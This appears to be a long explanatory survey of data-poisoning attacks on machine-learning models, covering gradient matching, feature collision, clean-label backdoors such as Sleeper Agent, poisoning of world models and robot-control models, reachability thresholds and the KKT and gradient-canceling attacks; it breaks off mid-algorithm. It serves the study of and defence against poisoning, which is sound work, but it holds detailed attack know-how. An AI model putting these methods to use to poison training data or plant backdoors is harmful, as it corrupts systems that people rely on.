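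The proposition's strongest assumption is that the gradient of the whole training set is aligned at every θ. The attacker aligns only the poison's gradient, and only at one θ. When 1% of the images are poisoned, the clean images could easily outweigh the poison.

Geiping and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, once on clean data and once on poisoned data. They measured the cosine between each minibatch's gradient and the adversarial gradient, and averaged it over each epoch. Early in training, the average was positive in both runs. It stayed positive in the poisoned run but turned negative in the clean run, where ordinary training worked against the mistake.

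This is direct evidence that a match made at one θ can carry over to others, but it shows only that the alignment holds on average. A minibatch of 128 images contains one or two poisoned images on average and often none, so many individual steps may still move the model away from the chosen mistake.

### Success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main CIFAR-10 experiments covered ten random cases, each with its own target, wrong label and set of images to alter. Geiping and colleagues made one set of poisoned images for each case and used it in training eight new victim networks. The attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting parameters, the order of its data or its random augmentations. The poisoned images made up 1% of the training set (500 images), and the perturbation bound was 16.

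When the victim did not use augmentation, the poison succeeded in all 80 runs. When the victim randomly cropped and mirrored its images, as most training programs do, success fell to 32.5%. Including the same operations in the attack, as in step 4 above, raised success to 91%. Accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 points. In a separate comparison on the same type of network, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%.

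The poison can match only one average gradient, so the attack weakens when it has several unrelated targets. With 1% of the data poisoned, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Poisoning 4% of the data raised the success rate for four targets to only 65%.

On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images with a bound of 8 succeeded against ResNet-18 in eight of ten cases (80%), with only one victim network per case. All the poison comes from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an attacker would need to control about half the images in that class.

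The attack can work even if the victim collects only some of the poison. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's training data, clean and poisoned alike, the attack still worked in all five ImageNet runs. With 70% removed, it worked in three of five.

An attack's success also depends heavily on the target, which averages over ten cases hide. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to make networks classify each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes. They tested each of the 900 attacks on eight victim networks. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

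Much of this variation can be predicted without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained networks on clean data from many random starts and recorded how often each network classified a picture correctly during training. Attacks on pictures that the networks often got wrong succeeded 94% of the time on average. For pictures that the networks almost always got right, the success rate fell as low as 47% in some classes.

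One way to predict which wrong class is easiest to induce is to compute the gradient of the loss on the target with each wrong label, then measure the smallest single step against that gradient that changes the clean model's answer. A defender can use such measures to find the inputs that most need protection, and an attacker who is free to choose a target can use them to pick an easy one.

### Why matching features is not enough

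The best-known earlier clean-label attack is feature collision, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. It starts from an ordinary picture b and searches for an altered version x that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target and f gives the signals in the network's next-to-last layer, called its features. The first term makes the poison's features resemble the target's, and the second makes the poison look like b to a human.

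Gradient matching covers every layer of the model, and feature collision can be seen as the special case that covers only the last. The last layer's gradient is the model's error multiplied by the features, so two examples with the same features and label produce the same gradient there.

Many companies adapt an existing network to a new task by retraining only its last layer, and in that case only the last layer's gradient matters. Shafahi and colleagues tested this case on a classifier of dogs and fish, using one poisoned picture for each of 1,099 targets, and every attack succeeded. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poison.

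When they retrained all the layers, a single poisoned picture failed. The early layers changed until the poison's features again resembled those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. They then used 50 poisons and blended a faint copy of the target into each. About 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded, but the victim network started from trained parameters and trained for only ten more epochs.

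Geiping and colleagues used the objectives of Poison Frogs and a successor, Bullseye Polytope, in their own algorithm and trained the victim models from scratch. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space.

| Objective | Success on a six-layer network (ε = 32) | Success on ResNet-18 (ε = 16) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
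| Poison Frogs | 53% | 1% |

Feature collision works reasonably well on the shallow network but almost never on the deeper one, though it remains relevant when the victim fine-tunes an existing model. In October 2026, Han and colleagues still used all three methods as representative attacks to test a new defence.

### From one photograph to an object or a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to misidentify a car cannot know exactly how the car will look in the picture. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, found that poison made from a single view usually failed on other views. They then matched the poison's gradient to the average gradient of ten photographs of a car and tested the result on the remaining photographs, about 90 per car.

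They also brought the length of the gradient back into the objective. A correctly labelled picture usually has a small gradient because the network already classifies it well, so poison whose gradient points in the right direction can still have little effect. The mislabelled target has a large gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore minimized the product of B and the squared distance between the two gradients, which favours poison whose gradient is close to the target's in both direction and length. This accounts for the second effect in the linear example.

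Averaged over four network designs on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 64% with the cosine alone to 83% with the product. Much of the gain came from one small network, where success rose from 30% to 76%, while on ResNet-18 it rose from 82% to 90%. The squared distance did well on CIFAR-10, but on a 100-class part of ImageNet it reached only 17%, compared with 48% for the cosine and 56% for the product.

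A backdoor has to work on even more varied inputs, so *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single target with many training images from one class, each given a small colourful patch and the attacker's chosen label. It then alters ordinary images of the chosen class until their gradient matches the average gradient of the patched images. None of the poisoned images contains the patch, so a person looking through the dataset cannot find the trigger.

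The basic method was too weak for this, so Souri and colleagues made two changes. They altered the images with the largest gradients, since these influence training most. They also retrained the surrogate four times while computing the poison, each time on the partly finished version, so that the poison would not work only against one fixed model. They reported that the two changes together raised the success rate by more than 250%.

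With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a bound of 16, ResNet-18 put 85% of patched test images into the attacker's class. The figure was 73% for MobileNet-V2, a compact network, and 75% for VGG11, an older design. Accuracy on images without the patch hardly changed. The attack's success depends heavily on the amount of poison. On ResNet-18, it fell to 50% with 100 poisoned images and to 25% with 50. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), most of the strongest clean-label backdoors still optimize their poison, as *Sleeper Agent* does.

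### When the victim trains differently from the surrogate

In most of these tests the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. Geiping and colleagues also used a public benchmark of 100 fixed cases, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a tighter bound of 8. Poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on new ResNet-18 networks, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture can match gradients on several architectures at once. Poison made on six surrogates, two of each type, succeeded 49% of the time on ResNet-18, 38% on MobileNet-V2 and 35% on VGG11.

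The 8% success rate on VGG11 may reflect the surrogate more than the victim. When Chen and colleagues repeated the benchmark with their combined objective and one ResNet-18 surrogate, success on VGG11 was still only 20%. But in their tests with cars, poison made on VGG11 succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18, 74% on MobileNet-V2, and 61% on a quite different network that uses attention layers. Poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded only 41% of the time on MobileNet-V2 and 17% on VGG11. ResNet-18, the usual choice in this research, transferred worst of the four surrogates they compared.

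Geiping and colleagues had to raise the bound to 32 to attack Google's AutoML service. They uploaded one poisoned version of ImageNet and trained on it five times. The wrong label was the top prediction in one run and among the top five in every run. Because they tested only one target, this indicates that the attack can work on such a service but doesn't show how often it would.

A mismatch in how the attacker and victim process images can weaken the attack as much as a mismatch in architecture. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 90% of the time when both sides used augmentation and 79% when neither did. Success fell to 63% when only the victim used augmentation and to 34% when only the attacker did. When the victim first compressed every training image with JPEG, success fell to almost zero, but accuracy dropped by eight points. Storing fewer shades of each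 colour cut success to 2.5% and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The attacker had not prepared for either treatment, so one who knew about them might do better.

A larger mismatch arises with adversarial training, in which the victim alters each image at every step to raise its loss and then trains on the altered version. This is meant to make the model resistant to adversarial examples, but it also changes the gradients that the poison produces. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Zhang, Song and colleagues poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16 and adversarially trained ResNet-18 on it, letting the victim change each pixel by up to 2. The original gradient-matching attack never succeeded in this setting.

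To adapt the attack, the attacker used a surrogate that had itself gone through adversarial training and pushed each poisoned image toward a high loss. The high loss left the victim's alterations less room to raise the loss further and so change the gradient. Success rose to 62.5%, but the same poison never worked on unaltered targets when the victim was a VGG-11 network. Against ordinary training, the adapted attack succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for the original.

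The attack's success can also depend on how long the victim trains. In one of their cases, the same poisoned dataset never worked after 40 epochs of adversarial training, worked in five of eight runs after 60 epochs, and worked in all eight after 80. The longer runs had begun to overfit, fitting the training images at the expense of new ones. An attacker who cannot see the victim's settings could not know which result to expect.

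### World models and robot control

The desired gradient can also come from something other than a mislabelled example. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies gradient matching to world models, which predict what will happen if a robot takes a given action. A planning program uses these predictions to choose among possible actions.

Their attack has two stages. The attacker first searches for a harmful world model that leads the planner to choose poor actions even though its predictions stay close to reality. The attacker then computes the gradient that would move the victim's current model toward the harmful one, and alters some of the recorded experience until training on it produces a gradient that points the same way. A second term in the objective keeps the changes about as large as the model's ordinary prediction errors, so they do not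 stand out.

In the main experiments, the attacker could change the recorded outcome in 10% of 5,000 fine-tuning records. The table gives the average score on five of the twelve simulated tasks, where higher is better. Random poison changes the records without being designed to steer training toward the harmful model. The last column shows the effect of installing the harmful model directly.

| Task | Clean data | Random poison | Matched poison | Harmful model installed |
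| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Robot arm, football | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

Matched poison lowered the average score more than random poison did on ten of the twelve tasks, although some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Random poison did more harm on the pushing task. On most tasks, the poison did only part of the harm that installing the harmful model would do, so finding a harmful model is easier than getting training to produce it.

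The attacker in this experiment had two advantages over one who poisons photographs. It knew the exact starting parameters for fine-tuning, so the gradient match was accurate at the start of the run. It could also change the outcomes that the model learns to predict, which in an image dataset would mean changing the labels. Hu and colleagues also tried the attack without knowing the victim's parameters, but describe those results as preliminary.

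Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, used gradient directions differently, to backdoor a robot-control model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. When they trained the model on ordinary and backdoored examples together, the cosine between the two groups' gradients settled at around −0.4, so training on each group partly undid the effect of the other. They added a faint perturbation to the poison, meant to put its gradient at right angles to that of the clean data rather than match it to a target's gradient. The model could then learn both tasks together.

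The attacker in this test could alter only the data, and calculated the perturbation on a public surrogate model trained on images and text. With the trigger visible, the robot carried out the attacker's action 83.5% of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 85.9% on another. It still completed 89% and 90% of its ordinary tasks. In a separate test, removing the perturbation cut the attack's success from 85% to 3%. The attack again depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Success on the first set of tasks fell to 23% and 14% with two surrogates trained on images alone.

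Earlier backdoor methods reached at most 13% in the same setting and ruined the robot's ordinary performance. The researchers attribute this to the conflict between gradients. That conflict cannot be an obstacle for every robot-control model, since Bühler and Schutera's backdoor worked without any gradient calculation.

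## Which model parameters poisoned data can produce

Hu and colleagues' robot experiments showed that a harmful model can be hard to produce by training even when it is easy to find. Some harmful models may be impossible to produce this way. Lu and colleagues study which parameters an attacker can produce by adding data, and how much data this takes. Their answer depends only on gradients at the chosen parameters, so an attacker or defender can often compute it without training a model.

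### The definition

Let w be the target parameters, the particular values of θ that the attacker wants training to produce. If training is to stop at w, the average gradient over the mixed data must be zero there. Lu and colleagues call w poisoning-reachable at poisoned share λ if some allowed poison satisfies

(1 − λ) × g(μ) + λ × g(ν) = 0

Here μ is the clean data, ν is the poison, and g is the average gradient at w. "Allowed" means within any limits on the poison, such as a valid range for pixels.

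Dividing by λ and rearranging gives the gradient that the poison must supply:

g(ν) = −g(μ) / ε_d

The gradient from the poisoned data must point in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient from the clean data, and the smaller the poison ratio ε_d, the larger the gradient each poisoned point must contribute.

Suppose an attacker wants training on the ten points from the earlier sections, all with x = 1 and y = 1, to produce w = −1. At w = −1, each clean point has a gradient of −1 − 1 = −2, so the ten together contribute −20. One poisoned point with x = 1 and y = −21 has a gradient of −1 + 21 = 20, which brings the sum to zero. Because the loss is convex, training on all eleven points settles at w = −1.

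Even with a million clean points, one poisoned point could cancel the gradient at w if its label were sufficiently extreme. Squared-error regression therefore has no minimum poison ratio when the attacker can choose any label. Adding regularization, a penalty on large parameters, does not change this, because the penalty only adds a fixed amount to the gradient that the poisoned point must cancel.

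Limits on the data affect how many poisoned points an attacker needs. If the collector rejects any point where x or y has an absolute value above 1, the largest gradient that one point can produce at w = −1 is 0.25, from x = 0.5 and y = −1. Cancelling the clean gradient then takes eight poisoned points for every clean one.

### Why more poison reaches more models

G is the set of all average gradients that allowed poison can produce at the parameters w. This set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, because an attacker who can produce two gradients can also produce any weighted average of them by mixing the two poisons.

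The first theorem of Lu and colleagues restates the definition in terms of the set G. The target is reachable at share λ exactly when G, multiplied by λ and then shifted by (1 − λ) × g(μ), contains zero.

The set grows as λ grows, provided that the attacker may also add copies of clean data. In the example, an attacker with a budget of twelve points could add two with y = −21 and ten copies of the clean point. The mix would have the same proportions as before, and its average gradient at −1 would still be zero. So if a target is reachable at one poisoned share, it is reachable at every larger share. (The theorem treats datasets as proportions, so with real data the attacker may have to round to whole points.)

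Some targets cannot be reached with any amount of poison. Suppose the collector accepts only x between 0.5 and 1 and y between 0 and 1. At w = −1, every acceptable point then has a gradient of −0.25 or lower. Negative gradients cannot average to zero, so even a dataset made entirely of poison could not produce this model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) corrects a misprint in the 2023 paper's statement of this point.

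### A threshold for logistic regression

In classification, a label can only be one of a few classes, so the attacker cannot make it more extreme, as they could in regression. The attack therefore needs a minimum poison ratio even when the inputs are unbounded.

In logistic regression with two classes, write the labels as +1 and −1 and let z be the signed input, x multiplied by its label. The loss and its gradient are

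ℓ = ln(1 + exp(−w·z)), with gradient −z / (1 + exp(w·z))

The number t = w·z is positive when the model classifies the point correctly, and larger when it is more confident.

The inner product ⟨w, g⟩ of the weights w and the gradient g is alone enough to get a threshold. It is the rate at which the loss would change if all the weights grew by the same proportion. For a single data point, it equals −t / (1 + exp(t)).

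If the target misclassifies many clean points, this number is usually positive on the clean data, because larger weights would make the model more confident in its mistakes. The poison has to supply an equal negative amount. A point contributes a negative amount only if the target classifies it correctly, and the amount has a limit. When t is small, the point has little influence on the size of the weights, and when t is large, the model already fits the point and its gradient is nearly zero. The strongest contribution is −0.278, at t = 1.278, where the target model gives the correct label a probability of 78%. (The exact constant is the solution of s × exp(s) = 1/e.)

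The poison must therefore satisfy ε_d × 0.278 ≥ ⟨w, g(μ)⟩, which gives the threshold:

τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.278, 0)

Below this poison ratio, no poison of any kind can make w a stopping point.

Suppose every clean point has signed input 1. For the target w = −1, the clean gradient is −1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = −0.731, so ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ = 0.731 and τ = 2.63. An attacker would need more than 2.5 poisoned points for each clean one. The next table shows the same calculation for other targets, and for a collector who rejects inputs with magnitude above 1.

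| Target w | Ratio needed with any input | Signed input of the best poison | Ratio needed with inputs up to size 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 6.33 | −0.64 | 6.33 |
| −1 | 2.63 | −1.28 | 2.72 |
| −0.1 | 0.19 | −12.8 | 1.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.018 | −128 | 1.01 |

All four targets misclassify every clean point, but the ratio needed with unlimited inputs ranges from 6.33 to 0.018. A defender who finds a high τ for one harmful model therefore can't assume that τ is also high for others that would do the same damage. An attacker who only wants wrong answers would choose the target in the last row.

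The last column shows the effect of a simple input limit. The targets that take few poisoned points without the limit require those points to have enormous inputs. If the collector rejects such inputs, the attacker needs at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. The limit raises the required ratio more than fiftyfold for w = −0.01 but doesn't change it for w = −2, where the best poison was already within the limit.

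Lu and colleagues point out that shrinking w towards zero lowers τ but leaves a two-class linear model's answers unchanged, because they depend only on the sign of the score. In one of their examples with three clean points, doubling the weights of the cleanly trained model also changes none of its answers, but producing the doubled model takes a poison ratio of about two-thirds. So τ measures how much poison is needed to produce particular parameter values, not how harmful those values are.

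Halving the weights also made the attack more effective in practice. For a target model of handwritten digits, it lowered the computed τ from 1.15 to 0.54. With 3% poison, far below either value, the loss of accuracy rose from 23 to 44 points. The attack did not reach either target, but it moved the model far enough towards them to do serious damage. An attacker whose poison ratio is below τ cannot produce the target parameters exactly, but τ does not measure how close the attacker can get.

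### Breakdown points

The breakdown point, an older measure from robust statistics that Hampel introduced, describes how much bad data an estimate can withstand. *A Modified Late Arrival Penalised User Equilibrium Model* (2024), a study of traffic flow, defines it as the largest proportion of outliers for which the estimate stays within a bounded distance of the estimate from clean data. Least squares has a breakdown point of zero, because a single bad point can move the estimate any distance. The median can withstand almost half of the data being bad.

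Reachability gives a more detailed answer than the breakdown point. In least squares, an attacker can move the estimate to any chosen value, not just far away. In logistic regression, the breakdown point can miss the danger because extreme outliers often pull the coefficients towards zero, where the estimate is bounded but the model has learned almost nothing. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) calls this "implosion breakdown" and illustrates it on simulated data, where five outliers shrink a coefficient and ten shrink it further. In the last rows of the table above, targets near zero likewise need very little poison when inputs have no limit.

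A method with a high breakdown point is not necessarily useful. *Breakdown and groups* notes that a rule that sets every logistic coefficient to zero, whatever the data, has the highest possible breakdown point, 1.

### Where the threshold is exact

The derivation of τ covered only the direction of w, but the poison must cancel the clean gradient's entry for every parameter. For two-class linear models, the attacker can do this by placing the poison on the line through the origin along the clean gradient. A linear model's gradient on a point is a multiple of that point's input, so the poison's gradient is parallel to the clean gradient. If the two gradients cancel along w, they therefore cancel in every entry.

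This makes τ the exact threshold for logistic regression with unlimited inputs. A target with positive ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is reachable exactly when the ratio is at least τ. If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is negative, any amount of poison is enough. Lu and colleagues prove the same kind of result for other losses that depend only on w·z, with a different constant for each. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, the constant is 1 instead of 0.278.

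The constant can also be zero. The perceptron loss doesn't penalize correctly classified points, so no poison can push training toward larger weights. An attacker must therefore replace all the data to reach any target that misclassifies a clean point. Lu and colleagues analyze a smoothed version of this loss but doubt that anyone should use it, because a model with all its weights at zero already has the lowest possible loss.

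They tested the threshold on a small two-dimensional dataset on which ordinary logistic regression makes no mistakes. They chose a grid of target models that get every point wrong, computed τ for each, and ran their gradient canceling attack. The attack reduced accuracy to zero only when the poison ratio reached τ. With ten input features, the attack often needed a poison ratio above τ. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding the best poison, which the theory does not cover.

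If inputs have limits, the threshold is still a valid minimum, but the true requirement may be much higher, as in the table. The same is true with more than two classes, where each class has its own weights and Lu and colleagues compress the requirement into a single number, which loses information. The constant that replaces 0.278 grows with the number of classes. It is about 1.1 for ten classes and 3.1 for 200, so the guaranteed minimum is about four and eleven times lower, respectively, than the two-class formula gives.

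In their experiments on ten and 200 classes, Lu and colleagues used the two-class constant anyway because it predicted the results better. The value of 1.15 for the digit model above comes from the formula with this constant, while the proven minimum for that target is only about 0.29. Attacks at ratios below the two-class formula's values failed to bring the gradient to zero. These failures support the formula as a rule of thumb, but they don't prove that no poison would work.

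### Neural networks

The last layer of a neural network is a linear model applied to features that the earlier layers compute. Lu and colleagues get a minimum ratio by applying the formula for several classes to this layer alone. However, the same poison must also cancel the gradient in the earlier layers, and real images must be able to produce the required features. The calculation doesn't check either condition, so the ratio actually needed could be much higher.

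Xu and colleagues used this minimum to predict which targeted attacks would succeed. For each photograph and wrong label, they computed τ for the altered network that their single-step test produces. The averages ranged from 0.04% to 0.34% of the data, below the 1% that their attacks used. For eight of the ten true classes, the wrong label that was hardest to induce had a higher average τ than the easiest one.

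Individual values varied so much that the standard deviation exceeded the average in every group. Each value also applies only to the network built by that single step. Another network might make the same mistake with less poison, so τ does not necessarily give the smallest amount that could cause it. It is more useful for ranking targets than for showing that any of them is safe.

For neural networks, a zero gradient also does not show that training will end at those parameters. For example, the simplest network with two layers predicts θ₁θ₂x. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, its gradient is zero whatever the data, so by the definition these parameters are reachable without any poison. But when the network is trained on the ten clean points from almost any other starting point, it reaches values whose product is 1. The gradient is zero at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 because the loss surface has a saddle point there, rising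 in some directions and falling in others.

With a convex loss, the loss is at its minimum wherever the gradient is zero, but minibatch training may not stay at that minimum. In the regression example, the average gradient at θ = −1 is zero only because ten clean points with gradients of −2 balance one poisoned point with a gradient of 20. If the program draws one point at a time with a learning rate of 0.5, a clean point moves θ from −1 to 0, while the poisoned point moves it to −11. The model settles at −1 only if the program lowers the learning rate during training.

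The definition therefore gives a condition that a harmful model must meet before training can settle on it. Lu and colleagues suggest adding further conditions, such as one on curvature to exclude saddle points. They also based the gradient canceling attack on this definition. The definition does not cover where a particular training run can end, given its starting point and number of steps.

### Counting poisoned points by comparing two models

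Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, had already found a minimum number of poisoned points by another argument. It uses losses instead of gradients and applies to convex models. If training produces w, then no rival θ can have a lower total loss on the mixed data. A rival that does better on the clean data must therefore do worse on the poison, and each poisoned point can make only a limited difference. Leaving out regularization, this gives

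number of poisoned points ≥ [L(w) − L(θ)] / max[ℓ(x, y; θ) − ℓ(x, y; w)]

where L is the total loss on the clean data and the maximum is over all allowed points. Any rival gives a valid minimum, and the best choice of rival gives the highest one.

In the earlier logistic example, with ten clean points, inputs up to size 1 and the target w = −0.1, the rival θ = 0 has a total clean loss 0.51 lower than the target's. One poisoned point can favour the target by at most 0.049, so the attacker needs at least 11 points. Rivals closer to the target raise the bound towards 11.05, so the true minimum is 12. Dividing 11.05 by the ten clean points gives the ratio of 1.11 in the table. If inputs have no limit and the rival is w shrunk very slightly, the same calculation gives a bound of τ times the number of clean points.

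Comparing losses takes input limits into account from the start, but it requires computing the maximum in the denominator, which can be hard. For logistic regression, Suya and colleagues could only approximate this maximum, and an estimate that is too low would make the bound too high. They therefore reported bounds only for support vector machines.

They also built an attack to see how close a real attacker could come. The attack repeatedly retrains the model and adds the point on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most. They proved that if the loss is convex and the regularization is suitable, the trained model approaches any target that some training set could produce. The next table compares the number of points the attack used with the minimum needed to produce the model it actually reached.

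| Data | Aim | Clean points | Minimum number of poisons | Number used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census records | Misclassify one group | 15,682 | 1,667 | 1,866 |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | 5% error | 13,007 | 874 | 1,737 |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | 15% error | 13,007 | 4,904 | 6,192 |
| Dogs against fish | 10% error | 1,800 | 15 | 32 |
| Dogs against fish | 30% error | 1,800 | 83 | 169 |

On the census records, the attack used at most 12% more poisoned data than the lower bound, so a better attack could use only slightly less. On the dog and fish data, it used about twice the lower bound. Either a more efficient attack exists or the bound is too low, but these results don't show which.

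### Two distinct points are enough

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) proved that for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, two distinct points can have the same effect as any set of poisoned points. An attack that needs 1,866 poisoned points can therefore use copies of just two, one for each class. Each is repeated as often as necessary, and the total number of points does not increase.

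The proof requires that, within each class, any point between two allowed points is also allowed. The attacker can then replace all the poison in a class with copies of a single point, located at the average of the original points weighted by how strongly each pulls on the model. For example, let w = −1 and take two poisoned points with signed inputs −2 and −0.5. Their combined gradient is 0.427. A point at −0.86 produces the same total with 1.67 copies, slightly fewer than the original two points.

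Fractional copies matter little in a large dataset, where rounding changes the proportions only slightly. Koh and colleagues used the result to hide poison from detectors that flag isolated points, since a point with hundreds of near-copies around it does not look isolated.

The theorem means that the attacker needs fewer distinct poisoned points, but not fewer in total. If τ is 2.63, the attacker still needs 2.63 poisoned points per clean point, even if many of them are copies. The theorem also does not carry over to networks with many classes. Lu and colleagues show that the number of distinct poisoned points must be at least the rank of the clean gradient in the last layer, which is the number of independent directions in that gradient. For a network with ten classes, this rank can be as high as nine.

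### Which datasets resist poisoning

All these results concern a target chosen in advance, but a defender usually wants to know the most damage any poison could do. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this question for two-class linear models in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They first compared the best known attacks on support vector machines, using 3% poison. The attacks did similar damage on each dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

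To explain the difference, they measured each dataset along the direction that the clean model uses to separate the classes. Along that direction, separation is the distance between the two class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and the permitted range is the distance between the most extreme inputs an attacker may use.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
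| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 6 against 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Census records | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits, 4 against 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs against fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email, spam or not | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Datasets with well-separated classes and a narrow permitted range resisted poisoning best. Accuracy on clean data did not reliably predict resistance. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised the error by 33 points.

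A short argument explains part of this pattern. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the mixed data, so the poisoned model's total cannot exceed the clean model's total on the same data. With losses such as the hinge loss, a model's error rate is never higher than its average loss. Together these give

error after poisoning ≤ clean model's loss on clean data + ε_d × the largest loss that an allowed point can cause the clean model

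If the clean model's average loss is 0.05 and no allowed point can give it a loss above 3, then 3% poison cannot push the error above 14%. If an allowed point can give it a loss of 11, the limit rises to 38%. Unlike τ, this bound covers every harmful model at once. But it is often loose, and it offers no protection when the range of allowed points is very wide.

Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack exactly for one simplified case. The inputs are single numbers, each class follows a bell curve of the same width, and the model chooses only a boundary and which class goes on each side. The best poison consists of the two most extreme allowed inputs, each with the wrong label. If the poisoning budget is large enough, this makes the model swap the two classes. For classes whose averages are four standard deviations apart, the error would rise from 2.3% to 97.7%. With a smaller budget,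 the poison can only shift the boundary.

The evidence from real data is a correlation across a few datasets, and it relies on known attacks, which may not be the strongest possible. A further test suggests that the permitted range matters. When the researchers filtered out extreme points in the Enron data, separation divided by range rose from 0.01 to 0.11, while separation divided by spread stayed the same. The best attack then raised the error to 28.8% instead of 34.8%. The classes still overlapped so much that they remained easy to confuse.

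Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a corresponding limit for targeted attacks in 2022, but it is still a conjecture. According to their Lethal Dose Conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n before an attacker can force a mistake on that input. If n were 500, a dataset of 50,000 images could tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned images. The conjecture applies to any learning method and also covers attackers who delete or alter data, but Suya and colleagues note that n is usually unknown and hard to determine.

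## Cancelling gradients so that training settles on a harmful model

An attacker can use the reachability condition to make poison for chosen harmful parameters. The poison's gradients must cancel the clean data's gradients at those parameters, so that training stops there. Lu and colleagues call their version of this attack gradient canceling. The attacker first finds a harmful model by changing a clean model's parameters directly, then computes the poison. Computing the poison doesn't require simulating training, because the parameters stay fixed while the poison changes.

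### The KKT attack

Gradient canceling refines the KKT attack that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang introduced in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The KKT attack is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimization problem. For a smooth convex loss with no constraints on the parameters, they require only that the gradient be zero.

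Koh and colleagues call the harmful target "decoy parameters". To find them, they take test points that the clean model fits poorly, flip their labels, add several copies to the clean data and train a model on the result. This model does badly on test data but fits the clean training data fairly well. A target that fitted the clean data badly would be hard to reach, since training would probably find another model with a lower loss.

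They then choose the poison that makes the total gradient at the decoy parameters as small as possible. For a two-class support vector machine, they need only two distinct poisoned points. Once the attacker fixes how many copies of each point to make, the problem is convex under the outlier filters they considered, so standard software can solve it. The attack tries several ways of dividing the copies between the two points, along with dozens of decoys, and keeps the most harmful result.

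On the Enron spam data, the KKT attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while an attack based on implicit differentiation took 286 minutes, even with a graphics processor. With 3% poison, the KKT attack raised the error from 3% to 22.5% against the most effective of five outlier filters, and the slower attack raised it to 18.3%. In both cases the attacker knew the test set. Attacks that aimed for a very harmful decoy and missed it sometimes did more damage than attacks that reached a milder one exactly.

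Lu and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and other losses. They replaced the convex solver with gradient descent and used more harmful targets.

### Finding a harmful model

The target parameters come from gradient-based parameter corruption (GradPC), which Sun and colleagues published in 2020. GradPC changes a trained model's parameters in a direction that raises the loss, and a limit, ε_w, caps the size of the change relative to the original parameters. The attacker corrupts a private copy to get the target, since an attacker who could change the victim's own model this way would not need poison.

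Harmful models are easy to find. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, GradPC with ε_w = 1 lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 92.4% to 21.5% and that of a small convolutional network from 99.1% to 13.0%. Random changes of the same size lowered accuracy almost as much, to 24.7% and 19.3%.

A larger corruption does more harm but also raises τ, the poison ratio needed to produce the target exactly. Lu and colleagues therefore used a corruption of ε_w = 1 for logistic regression but only 0.5 for the two neural networks they trained on MNIST.

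### Computing the poison

With the target w fixed, the attacker minimizes

½ ‖g(μ) + ε_d × g(ν)‖²

where g(μ) is the average gradient of the clean data at w, g(ν) is that of the poison, and ε_d is the poison ratio. The objective is zero exactly when the two cancel. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Copy a random sample of clean training examples to serve as the first version of the poison.
2. Compute g(μ) once.
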